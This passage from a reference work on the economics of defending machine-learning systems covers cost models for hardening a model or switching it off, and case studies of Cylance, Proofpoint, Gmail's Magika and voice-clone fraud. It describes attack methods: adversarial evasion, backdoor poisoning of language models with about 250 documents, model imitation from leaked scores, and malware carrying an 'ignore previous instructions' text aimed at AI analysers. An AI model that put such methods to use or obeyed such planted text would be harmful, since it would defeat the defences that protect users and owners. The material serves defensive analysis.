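where *D* is now the extra training cost per prediction. Suppose the retailer spends an extra $1 million on training and handles ten million requests before it has to retrain, which comes to $0.10 per request. If hardening costs half a percentage point of accuracy (*z* = 0.005), an error must cost about $22 before hardening is worthwhile. A company that spread the same expense over a billion requests would need errors costing only 22 cents. And if *z* is larger than *pA*, hardening loses money whatever an error costs.

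Few owners have published how much accuracy they would lose by hardening a model, but Google has. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to a file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases. When they tried adversarial training, a version trained to withstand small changes was 97% accurate on ordinary files, down from 99%, and one trained on somewhat larger changes was less than 90% accurate. If a successful attack did Google 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the first version would be worth using once attacks exceeded about one file in 4,900. The second, taken as 90% accurate, would be worth using once they exceeded one in 1,000.

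Those figures overstate the benefit of hardening. The formula assumes that a hardened model withstands every attack, but both versions failed almost every time when an attacker changed more of the file than the training had covered. Google deployed a different defence developed by Nasr and colleagues, which relies on keeping some details of the production model secret. With it, even a well-resourced attacker who altered more of the file succeeded only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues wanted Magika to stop being the weakest part of Gmail's defences, which is a more practical goal than the immunity assumed in the formula.

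### When to switch the model off

Raff and colleagues compare two models and leave out the option of using neither. The following extension is this reference's own. Let *b* be the amount an owner saves per decision by using the model instead of the fallback, counting the fallback's mistakes but not yet the model's. The owner should keep the ordinary model running as long as

*b* > *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*.

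Say the retailer's fallback is a team of clerks, and the model saves $0.50 per request. An ordinary error costs $1, because a clerk has to sort out a complaint, and a successful false claim costs $500. The model is 95% accurate. The retailer should then switch it off when *p* exceeds about 0.09%, or one request in 1,100.

| Situation | Share of attacks | Cost of errors per request | Gain over clerks |
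|---|---|---|---|
| Few people know of the weakness | 0.02% | $0.15 | $0.35 |
| The weakness becomes public | 0.2% | $1.05 | −$0.55 |
| Public, but a clerk must approve refunds above $50 | 0.2% | $0.15 | $0.35, less the clerks' time |
| Public, but the retailer hardens the model and loses 2 points of accuracy | 0.2% | $0.14 | $0.36, less the training cost |

The first two rows describe the same model, equally easy to fool in both. Publicity alone raises the number of attacks tenfold, which at a million requests a month turns a gain of $350,000 into a loss of $550,000. An owner who kept a vulnerable model while its weakness was obscure should therefore reconsider as soon as somebody publishes the weakness, even if the owner already knew everything in the publication.

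In the third row, the retailer uses a compensating control. It caps an attacker's gain at $50, which raises the limit on *p* tenfold, to 0.9%, without changing the model. The limit also rises if some attacks fail. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a third of attacks on the retailer succeeded, it could tolerate attacks on about 0.27% of requests without the cap.

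Publicity may also wear off. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) point out in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* that cyberattacks come in bursts, for instance after somebody discovers a vulnerability. In their model, each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while. With the values in one simulation, an attack triggers 0.6 others on average, which makes the long-run rate of attacks two and a half times what it would be without this effect. They find that a defender who adjusts spending as attacks arrive does considerably better than one who fixes it in advance. For the retailer, the equivalent would be to switch the model off for a few weeks and then look again, which works only if the retailer still has the clerks.

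Both formulas count only the owner's costs. The retailer pays for false refunds itself, so the formula includes that loss. When an attacker cancels a patient's appointment, the patient bears most of the harm, so a hospital that entered only its own losses under *c*ₐ would keep the assistant running too long.

### Which attacks an average company should worry about

Raff and colleagues estimate the quantities in their formula for three kinds of attack and three kinds of attacker:

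| Attack | Attacker can only submit inputs and see answers | Attacker knows some details of the model | Attacker knows everything about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extracting data or copying the model | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

They call an attack "realistic" if it could happen in practice with a reasonable chance of success, and they think a hardened model would be an important defence only against these attacks. An attack is "solvable" if the owner can stop it well enough by other means. It is "unrealistic" if it is unlikely unless the owner is negligent, and "impractical" if the attacker would need so much information that the attempt isn't worth the expense.

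Evasion is realistic because an attacker needs no more access than an ordinary user has. Owners can guard against the extraction of personal data with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the answers reveal very little about any one person's record. The US Census Bureau and Google have used it. Raff and colleagues argue that copying a model seldom makes sense because the thief could build one for a similar price and a copy will never be better than the original. An attacker who knows everything about a system has probably broken into it already and can do the damage directly. For example, someone with access to a hospital's computers who wants to change a cancer diagnosis would find it easier to edit the record than to alter a scan so that a model misreads it.

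These ratings are opinions. Raff and colleagues say they inferred them from each scenario and "our judgment". The ratings are words such as "low" and "large", so nobody can put them into the formula. In 2025 they added that the ratings apply to an average company and may be wrong for a particular one. The ratings were wrong for Gmail, where attackers could easily get complete knowledge of the model. Google had published Magika as open-source software and was running the same version in production, so any attacker could download it and practise attacking it.

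Raff and colleagues also name the owners who do need hardened models. Governments face hostile states that have the money to try every kind of attack at once. Banks are worth attacking continually because the rewards are high. Companies whose models are built into many other companies' products are attractive targets because one successful attack reaches all the customers. The paper's case studies add a fourth group, makers of software that attackers can take apart on their own computers, such as the antivirus company Cylance. Hospitals are not on the list because criminals currently earn more from them with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

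### Changing the process before the model

For everyone else, Raff and colleagues recommend changing how the organisation uses the model. Most of their suggestions reduce *p* in the formula.

An owner can make inputs harder to submit, for example by requiring a credit card or a registered device. It can add fixed rules written by people, or retrain the model every quarter so that an attack which took months to prepare no longer works. Against poisoning, it can attach a digital signature to each training example and its label, which would reveal any later tampering. If it discovers poisoned data, it can go back to an earlier copy. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the signature doesn't help if the example was already malicious when the owner collected it.

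One of the eight case studies by Raff and colleagues concerns a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals fooled it with animated versions of stolen photographs and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and sign their invoices with a cryptographic key. This would probably have worked better than any improvement to the face recognition, but it would have been less convenient, and in many businesses convenience is the reason for using a model. They concede that such measures require some effort from users and staff. That effort reduces *b* in the switch-off formula, and an owner who keeps adding checks to a model may end up with something no better than the fallback.

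They recommend one measure to every owner, attacked or not: take a random sample of the model's decisions and have people check them thoroughly. This puts an upper limit on *p*. If the retailer's auditors examined about 3,300 randomly chosen requests and found no attack, it could be 95% confident that *p* was below 0.09%, the level at which it should switch the model off. This assumes the auditors can recognise an attack, and the result would be out of date as soon as the weakness became public.

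### How much to spend on protection

An older result concerns the size of the security budget. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should pay to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm does nothing more, *L* the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks, and *S*(*m*, *v*) the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent *m* on extra protection. The expected net benefit of the spending is

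(*v* − *S*(*m*, *v*))*L* − *m*.

The firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. For two families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best *m* is less than *vL*/e, or about 37% of the loss the firm would expect without the extra protection.

The best amount is often much less. Suppose *S* = *v*/(1 + *m*/100,000), *L* = $400,000 and *v* = 50%, so the firm initially expects to lose $200,000. It should spend about $41,000, or 21% of the expected loss, which reduces an attacker's chance of success from 50% to 35%. The firm should stop there even though it still expects to lose $141,000, because further protection would cost more than it saved.

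The second family of functions describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect when it is very vulnerable. With comparable numbers, the firm should spend nothing on protection if *v* is below about 10%, because the information is safe enough, or above about 70%, because the money would achieve too little. A model that attackers can fool almost every time may well be above 70%, and its owner would then do better to spend the money on limiting the damage or on the fallback.

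*Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007), published by the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Gordon and Loeb worked, presented the 37% limit as a general rule, but the original proof covered fewer cases. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) summarises later work that extended the proof to every function *S* that is "log-convex", meaning roughly that each further dollar cuts the remaining probability of a breach by no larger a percentage than the one before. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm cares only about average losses, that no loss would be catastrophic, that the firm can buy protection in small amounts with no fixed cost, and that the probability of an attack does not change.

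Hardening a model violates at least two of these assumptions. Adversarial training is a single large expense, since a company can't usefully buy a tenth of it, and publicity changes the probability of an attack. The limit is still a useful check on a proposal. Before the weakness became public, the retailer expected to lose 10 cents per request to attackers, so the limit was 37% of that, or 3.7 cents. Two points of lost accuracy would cost it 2 cents in ordinary errors, leaving 1.7 cents for training. An owner may also have reason to wait. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and finds that the prospect of a sudden technological change can lower the best level of spending today.

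### How often people attack models

All these calculations need a value for *p*, and hardly any owner has one. AI Village's *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, a practitioner's essay, says that even a spam filter's error rate over the past day is extremely hard to measure. The number of user complaints is a good substitute, but complaints arrive late and depend on users' moods. Averages can also mislead, since a detector that catches 99.995% of all malware might be useless to a customer if it catches only 99% of ransomware.

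Many researchers believe that sophisticated attacks on models are rare. The best-known evasion methods use the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect the output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence that real intruders have used gradients to evade detection. Intruders can't normally see a deployed detector's gradients, and simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are easier to make. According to the AI Village essay, attackers who use malware also rely mostly on manual tricks.

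Black-box attacks, which require no inside knowledge of the model, may also work less well than the research literature implies. Researchers have reported fooling image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud services, found them less effective, and attributed the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier studies.

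Nasr and colleagues agree that real attackers have seldom used gradients against a production system, and give the usual explanation that some other method is nearly always easier. They present Gmail as an exception because fooling the scanners that specialise in one type of malware is laborious, whereas an attacker who fooled Magika could have a file sent to the wrong scanner. They demonstrated this attack with Google's permission and sent malware only to their own accounts, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible and perhaps attractive, but not that any criminal had tried it.

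Whether criminals compute gradients matters less to an owner than this debate suggests. The people who defrauded the Chinese tax office used stolen photographs and deepfakes. An owner deciding whether to switch a model off should therefore count every deliberate attempt to fool it toward *p*, however crude. The *p* for hardening is smaller because it includes only the attacks that a hardened model would resist, and adversarial training against subtle changes may do nothing about a convincing false document. Evidence that gradient attacks are rare is therefore a good argument against paying for hardening, but it does little to justify keeping a vulnerable model in service.

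Attackers also choose their targets, so *p* can change, but the formula treats it as fixed. If the retailer's model pays out $500 on a false claim and people notice, more of them will submit false claims.

### Cheaper attacks

The rating of poisoning as "unrealistic" has held up worst. Raff and colleagues argued that an attacker who had to alter a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. Researchers used to assume that poisoning a language model required control of some percentage of its training data, which for the largest models would be an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears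 only when the input contains a particular phrase. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models (trained them further for a particular purpose), the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their percentage.

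Anyone who trains a language model on text from the public web can therefore no longer assume that poisoning takes too much effort, since an attacker could plausibly publish 250 documents there. This does not make poisoning a pressing danger for every company. The backdoor in the main experiment did little harm, the largest models in use are far bigger than 13 billion parameters, and further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor in another experiment. A retailer that trains a small model on its own refund records is in much the same position as before. The cost formula is a poor guide to poisoning because it adds a cost for each attacked input, whereas one successful poisoning can affect the model's decisions until somebody notices.

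AI agents may change other ratings. Raff and colleagues often dismiss an attack because it takes skill or patience, and Nasr and colleagues observe that people who can write effective malware often don't know how to fool a model. An agent could supply the missing skill and patience, as the break-in through MONAI Label suggests. Since agents make conventional attacks easier too, fooling the model may remain the less attractive option. But an owner who relied on an attack being difficult in 2023 should check whether it still is.

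Raff and colleagues advise most companies to postpone hardening. But they also write that if a company improves only its ordinary security, fooling its models will eventually become the easiest way in, so its long-term plan should at least include robustness. An owner can use the formula to decide when to stop postponing, provided that somebody keeps the value of *p* up to date.

### Ranking the risks with FRAME

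An owner with several models, or with one model open to many kinds of attack, also has to decide which model or attack to examine first. In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) criticised machine learning specialists for equating reducing risk with building more robust models, and proposed scoring an organisation's data, models and security controls instead. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automated most of this work.

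FRAME is meant for people who know their own system but not the research on attacks. They choose one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fill in a questionnaire about the system, about what that attacker can see and change, and about how much harm different failures would do. For each attack on a long list, the software then estimates three things:

1. Feasibility, by multiplying the scores for everything the attack requires, such as access to the training data. If one requirement is impossible to meet, the risk is zero.
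2. The chance of success, from a database of published experiments. Experiments on similar systems count for more.
3. The harm, from the owner's answers. (The printed formula for this step gives lower scores to more harmful attacks, contrary to the accompanying text, so it is presumably a misprint.)

Multiplying the three gives a risk score from 0 to 10.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems that organisations were using, including a malware detector for email, a controller for satellite beams and a model that ranks product reviews for an online marketplace. For the review model, they considered an attacker posing as a buyer. The highest score, 5.98, went to an evasion attack in which the attacker keeps submitting different versions of a review to see which rank well. Attacks that would slow the system down scored less than 3. The marketplace's staff agreed with this order, because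 fake reviews would damage its reputation, while users would soon notice a delay. Unusually, privacy attacks ranked high for the email detector, because the messages were sensitive and protected by law.

Three specialists in attacks on machine learning gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across the six systems. This is limited support, because the specialists saw the rankings before they judged them and scored them as a group. The staff who endorsed the results had also supplied the answers the software used to calculate them. Nobody compared the scores with actual attacks. The database also has errors. A language model extracted the records from research papers, and when Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. If published success rates are too high, as the tests on cloud services suggest, FRAME's scores will be too high as well, although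 the ranking may still be right.

Shapira and colleagues also showed how an owner could reassess a system after hardening it. They assumed that adversarial training would cut the success rate of evasion attacks on the review model to 30%. This lowered what had been the top score from 5.98 to 1.80, below the scores of the attacks that slow the system down. But FRAME does not subtract anything for the honest reviews that the hardened model would rank wrongly. Shapira and colleagues leave the effect of defences on performance to future work, so the marketplace would have to measure *z* itself.

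## Two security products that were fooled in 2019

Companies buy some models, such as malware detectors and spam filters, to keep attackers out, so the people who send the most harmful inputs all have a reason to fool them. Even so, a weakness in one of these products is seldom a reason to switch it off. Attackers who fool a refund model get money, whereas a detector that misses a malicious file leaves the customer roughly where it would have been with no detector, and it still catches undisguised malware. The customer can instead add other protection or buy a different product. In 2019 researchers publicised weaknesses in two such products, Cylance's antivirus software and Proofpoint's email filter.

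### Cylance's malware detector

Traditional antivirus software searches files for signatures, byte patterns extracted from known malware. Cylance, a subsidiary of BlackBerry, built its product around a neural network that scored each program on thousands of features. Such a model can detect malware that nobody has catalogued.

On 18 July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced a "universal bypass" of the product. Its two researchers had found a bias in the model that let them disguise almost any malicious program with the same simple change. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they took about a week to do the analysis, develop the bypass and write the blog post.

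The researchers reported that the method worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019. They also tried it on 384 other malicious files. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) put the success rate at 88.54% for the strongest version of the change, while SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* put it at over 83%. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reported that Cylance's own tests produced a rate of 50%, but CERT/CC thought the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort either way.

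BlackBerry (2019) replied on 21 July, three days after the announcement. It denied that the bypass was universal and described it as a way past one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". The product also had memory defence, script control and device control, which did not depend on the model's score. But Skylight Cyber had run disguised programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance, which had not stopped them. The strength of this evidence depends on which of the other protections the researchers had switched on.

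BlackBerry made three changes:

1. It added checks to the software that extracts a file's features, so as to detect tampering.
2. It adjusted the model to notice when a few features had too much influence on the score.
3. It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

BlackBerry had made these changes to the model in its cloud by 21 July, and a new version for customers' computers was to follow within days. That was fast for a repair to a model. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, had told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block the published trick but that attackers would easily get round the block. Fixing the underlying bias would mean choosing different features, retraining the model and validating it rigorously. BlackBerry published no test results with its statement, so outsiders could not tell how much of this work it had done.

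Cylance told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. In a note published on 1 August, CERT/CC said it expected the patch to stop the particular attack and make similar ones harder to find, but it thought the remaining features were "almost certainly" enough for attackers to build others. It inferred this from other kinds of model, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence that the same was true for files. If CERT/CC was right, Cylance had mitigated the general weakness but remediated only one instance of it.

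On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition after the patch. Cylance had told the researchers that the enterprise edition was fixed, but they could not verify this.

### What Cylance's customers could know and do

Before July 2019 a customer had almost no way to learn of the bias. Independent laboratories measure how much malware an antivirus product catches and how many false alarms it raises. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) points out that these laboratories still do not measure how easily someone can evade the product. The German laboratory AV-TEST certified Cylance's home edition three times between June and October 2020, while its protection score fell from 4.5 to 2.5 out of 6. A customer could tell from these scores that the product was missing malware, but not whether anyone was disguising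 the malware.

Customers heard about the bypass at the same time as attackers. Skylight had not warned Cylance in advance because, as Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity, the researchers "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". They held back the details that would have made the attack easy to copy, then published them in September.

The alert that the US government emailed to subscribers on 2 August, CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), warned that a remote attacker could "take control of an affected system". In the version now in its archive, CISA says only that an attacker could bypass detection. The correction affects how urgently customers need to act, because an attacker who can fool the detector must still get a malicious file onto the computer and get it to run, and the customer can interfere with both steps.

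CERT/CC therefore advised customers to consider other safeguards in addition to the patch, such as scanning files at the email server or at the web proxy through which employees download them. Computers that connected to Cylance's services would install the patch automatically. Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure* passed on further advice to restrict administrator accounts and to set the product's memory protection and script control to block threats. The advice about these settings suggests that some customers had paid for additional safeguards that they were not using.

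Deciding whether to replace the product was harder. Integris, an IT company that supplied Cylance to its clients, assured them that it was still safe if they kept it up to date, but Integris had an interest in saying so. Ashkenazy thought that Symantec's and Trend Micro's products relied too little on machine learning for this kind of bypass to work, and that Deep Instinct's and Endgame's might be susceptible. A customer who switched to Symantec or Trend Micro would probably have been safer from this attack. But the Skylight researchers also wrote that, with enough time, they had always managed to get a given program past a given antivirus product. They also credited Cylance with catching a slightly altered hacking tool that more than half of its competitors missed.

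Replacing the product would therefore have made evasion more laborious, but it might have worsened detection of new malware, and the customer would have had to reinstall software on every computer. Adding a second, different detector at the email server looks like the better purchase. Most of the people Mello interviewed in *When machine learning is hacked* recommended some such combination. Many of them worked for competing vendors, but Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, whose product was among those Ashkenazy suspected, conceded that old-fashioned signatures recognise known malware better than machine learning does.

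### Proofpoint's spam filter

Proofpoint's product sits between the internet and a company's mailboxes. It recorded details of its spam scores in email headers, which recipients rarely look at. Researchers showed in 2019 that someone who collected enough of these scores could build an imitation of the scoring model and use it to learn what kind of email the original would rate favourably.

The finding received a CVE ID. The record in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), dates from 30 March 2020 and describes an attacker whose goal is to deliver malicious emails. In Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company did not deny that someone could copy the model, but argued that the copy was of little use:

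- The model was one of two spam engines that the "vast majority" of customers used together. The other updated itself in real time and differently for each recipient, so nobody could copy it in the same way.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- The score that the researchers had imitated was an intermediate result, which the product did not use directly to block spam.
- Other parts of the product looked for viruses and malware, and the finding did not affect them.

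Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low", on the CVSS scale. The rating covers only a small leak of information, which understates the harm of a technique for getting unwanted emails delivered. Proofpoint also classed its remedy in the rating as a temporary fix. The company kept the model in service and left customers to change their own settings.

Proofpoint's customers were much better informed than Cylance's, because the advisory told them which engine was affected and what to do. They could configure the product to reject messages to nonexistent addresses, because the automatic replies to such messages could carry the scores back to an attacker. They could also stop the product from adding the scores to emails, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective. Both measures keep new scores from an attacker, but an existing imitation could still be used.

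Most customers would have gained very little by replacing the filter, because a competitor's filter might also be open to imitation and they would be less likely to know about it. But a company that used only the affected engine had reason to switch on the second engine or, if it could not, to consider another product.

### Why the two weaknesses needed different remedies

Raff and colleagues use a cost model to advise most companies against hardening, but they consider a more robust model "one of the only viable options" for Cylance. They think Proofpoint needed no particular remedy, because the researchers who fooled its filter had left several other parts of it untouched.

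The difference is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Raff and colleagues take their account of Proofpoint's other layers from Proofpoint's own advisory. BlackBerry made the same argument about Cylance's other layers, but somebody had tested Cylance's product by running disguised malware on a protected machine. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Proofpoint's whole product. The consequences also differed, because the affected Proofpoint engine handled only spam, while a mistake by Cylance's model could let a hostile program run.

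A stronger reason for treating the cases differently is where the model runs. Cylance installed its detector on customers' computers, so that it could judge a program before the program ran. Anyone could buy a copy, and an attacker with a copy has several advantages:

- They can take the software apart and study how it scores files.
- They can try any number of disguises without the vendor noticing.
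- They know before the attack whether a disguise works against that version.

The vendor then has to get the repair onto every machine, including those that rarely connect. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Skylight chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download, and that the researchers also tried to get CrowdStrike's product but found it harder to obtain. Restricting sales would therefore offer some protection, but it is hardly practical for makers of home antivirus software.

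An attacker has to send inputs to a model on a server to probe it. The owner can watch for suspicious patterns, limit the number of attempts and change the model for everybody at once. The owner can also choose how much the model's answers reveal. Proofpoint's product was fooled because its answers revealed too much.

Keeping a model on a server gives little protection if the same model is available elsewhere, as Google found with Magika, a model that identifies file types in Gmail and that Google had also published. Nasr and colleagues tested whether retraining the production model, so that its parameters differed from those of the public one, would protect it. When attackers changed ten bytes, attacks designed on one retrained model fooled another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attackers had the exact model. But the rate rose again when attackers trained several imitations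 and looked for changes that fooled all of them. An owner that has published a model therefore cannot make it secret again just by retraining it.

### How easily attackers evade malware detectors today

Cylance's model dates from 2019. Commercial products now commonly combine signature matching, a model that examines the file, and a test run in an isolated environment. Vendors keep the details secret, so Ponte and colleagues built 37 versions of such a system and attacked them with disguised copies of 700 malicious programs.

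In the most robust version, the signatures alone stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Signatures, the old technique that machine learning was supposed to replace, were thus an effective defence for the model as long as the vendor kept them secret. This supports CERT/CC's 2019 advice to keep using signatures and rules.

Extra layers did not always help, however. The most robust version needed at least four seconds per file on average, because it sent almost every harmless program through all three stages. Faster versions skipped the third stage, the test run, when the second was confident a file was harmless. One of these caught 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false alarms, which would look excellent in a product test. But an attacker who fooled its second stage usually defeated the whole system, and the test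 run stopped almost nothing that reached it. Ponte and colleagues did not try to deceive the test run directly, so even their most robust version is probably easier to evade than their figures indicate.

Tests on commercial products have had mixed results. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes a small alteration that leaves malware working but reduced the share of malicious files caught by one experimental detector from 87.5% to 30%. When the researchers submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, 54.5% fewer engines flagged them on average. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used the same website, which then ran 70 engines, and found that most of the ten leading products resisted its disguised files well, but some others were highly vulnerable. VirusTotal scans may not use every layer of the product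 that a customer installs, so both studies may overstate the danger to customers. Still, the second study suggests that the choice of product now matters a good deal, and buyers cannot choose well from detection scores alone.

Researchers have also designed models that resist the kind of disguise used against Cylance. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on models whose malware score never falls when certain features increase. An attacker who can only add such features to a file therefore cannot make it look more harmless. The experiments still show the usual trade-off between robustness and detection.

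AI is making security products easier to evade. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches company computers for signs of a break-in. In *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026), SpecterOps, a company that tests clients' defences by attacking them, says such testers used to share their ways around EDR products privately. It expects the techniques to become "very public" now that language models can help analyse the products. Windows Central described a researcher who trained a language model to write malware, rewarding it for programs that worked and set off fewer alerts in Microsoft Defender. Its programs got past Defender about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's Claude. The experiment used models from 2025, so its figures are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the far stronger models of late 2026.

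Some vendors now use language models to analyse suspicious files, which gives attackers another model to fool. In 2025 Check Point Research found malware containing text that told any AI system reading it to ignore previous instructions. The malware looked unfinished, and the researchers thought it might be a trial.

### Whether an evasion counts as a vulnerability

Cylance's weakness was more serious than Proofpoint's, but only Proofpoint's received a CVE ID. CERT/CC's note on Cylance lists the CVE ID as "None". The year before, as Vulners' *CVE-2018-12238* records, an ID had been given to a method of altering files so that a signature-based engine in Norton and Symantec products would miss them. The effect on customers was much the same as with Cylance.

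Spring and colleagues argued in 2020 that the rules allowed CVE IDs for flaws in trained models. Some large companies disagree. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* holds that susceptibility to crafted inputs is a statistical property of all models, so an ID for one model would give users nothing to act on. NVIDIA would give IDs to flaws in the surrounding software, and perhaps to models with deliberately planted backdoors. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also places evasion and poisoning outside the CVE list's scope, but regards this as a gap that the industry should close.

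NVIDIA's argument is convincing for the general fact that models can be fooled. It is less convincing for Cylance's bias, which was in a particular product, affected versions from before a known date and had a patch. NVIDIA asks whether an ID would help users identify and fix the problem. Here it would have, because a scanner could have found computers that had not connected to Cylance since 21 July and were still running the old model.

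The CVE list does contain some flaws of this kind. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts entries from 2021 to 2025 into three categories, one of which is "Adversarial AI". The labels are also improving. NVD filed Proofpoint's flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for ordinary programming mistakes, but Cisco reports that in 2024 the maintainers of the catalogue of weakness types revised its entry on adversarial inputs as part of their work on AI. Cylance's bypass eventually got a number in a separate database of AI flaws (AVID, 2023), but the IT departments that ran Cylance in 2019 were unlikely to be checking that database four years later.

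Vendors do not consistently treat evasions as ordinary vulnerabilities. Cylance and Proofpoint each published a response and recommended or made changes, much as they would have for a software flaw, but only after outsiders had made the findings public. A vendor that discovers a similar bias itself can correct it in a routine model update without telling anyone. A customer that wants to be told about such corrections has to ask for this in its contract, because they will usually have no CVE ID for a vulnerability scanner to look up.

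## Voice authentication after voice cloning

Banks and government agencies adopted voice recognition in the 2010s so that callers could speak a phrase instead of remembering a PIN or answering security questions. If a bank's system accepts an impostor, it lets a stranger into a customer's account, whereas a malware detector that misses a file usually leaves a company no worse off than if it had no detector. In 2023 journalists got into their own accounts by playing artificial copies of their voices. The organisations they tested still offered voice recognition in 2026.

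### How the system decides whether to accept a caller

To enrol in voice authentication, callers to Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service, say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*. Software turns the recordings into a voiceprint, which Australian Government Architecture describes as a mathematical model of the features that distinguish a person's voice. Some banks don't require a set phrase. Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* says the bank can build a voiceprint while customers talk to its staff about something else.

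When a caller claims to be an enrolled customer, the system compares a sample of the caller's voice with the customer's stored voiceprint and produces a confidence score. *What is Voice ID?*, a page from the Irish bank AIB, says the bank's voiceprints cover more than 100 characteristics, including pitch, accent and vocal tract length.

Even the right person never matches perfectly, because of background noise or a bad line. The owner therefore has to choose a threshold *t*, and the system accepts any caller who scores at least *t*. This produces two error rates:

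false match rate = share of impostors' attempts that score *t* or more

false non-match rate = share of customers' own attempts that score less than *t*

Raising *t* lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover people who log in to US government systems, require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better from any biometric system and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. NIST explains that owners usually favour a low false match rate because a rejected customer can try again or prove their identity in another way. In the year to June 2022, Centrelink callers used voice verification 56,000 times each working day, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. If 5% of those attempts had failed, staff would have had to identify callers by other means 2,800 times a day.

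The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to sound like the customer. A voice clone is synthetic speech from a model trained on recordings of a particular person. If a clone's scores were distributed exactly like the customer's own, a threshold that accepted 95% of the customer's calls would also accept 95% of the clone's, and raising the threshold would reject both equally. Suppliers therefore add a second model, which they call liveness detection, to check for signs of synthetic or recorded speech. It has its own threshold and its own two error rates.

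Most of the available figures for these detectors come from companies that sell them. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* (2023) reports that Nuance, which supplied Centrelink's system, claimed 86 to 99% accuracy in detecting synthetic voices. If that is the share of clones the detector catches, an attacker with ten independent tries would have about a 10% chance of getting past it at least once at 99% accuracy (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and a 78% chance at 86% (1 − 0.86¹⁰). Ten is the number of consecutive failures that NIST allows a biometric system with a good detector before it must slow the caller down. Real tries are not independent, because a poor clone may fail every time, but an attacker can improve the clone between calls.

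A detector's laboratory results may not hold on a telephone line. The Spanish company Veridas passed a test that required its detector to block every "level 1" attack, the easiest category in the international standard. But *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) says that detectors which do well in controlled settings often lose accuracy on real calls because of noise, compression and distortion. To know how well a detector works, owners therefore have to test it on their own phone lines, with clones made by current software.

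### The demonstrations of 2023

People had fooled these systems without AI. In 2017 a BBC reporter's twin brother imitated him well enough to pass HSBC's voice check, an episode the Senate Banking Committee (2023) cited in a letter to American banks. Few customers have a twin, so banks could reasonably treat this as a rare exception.

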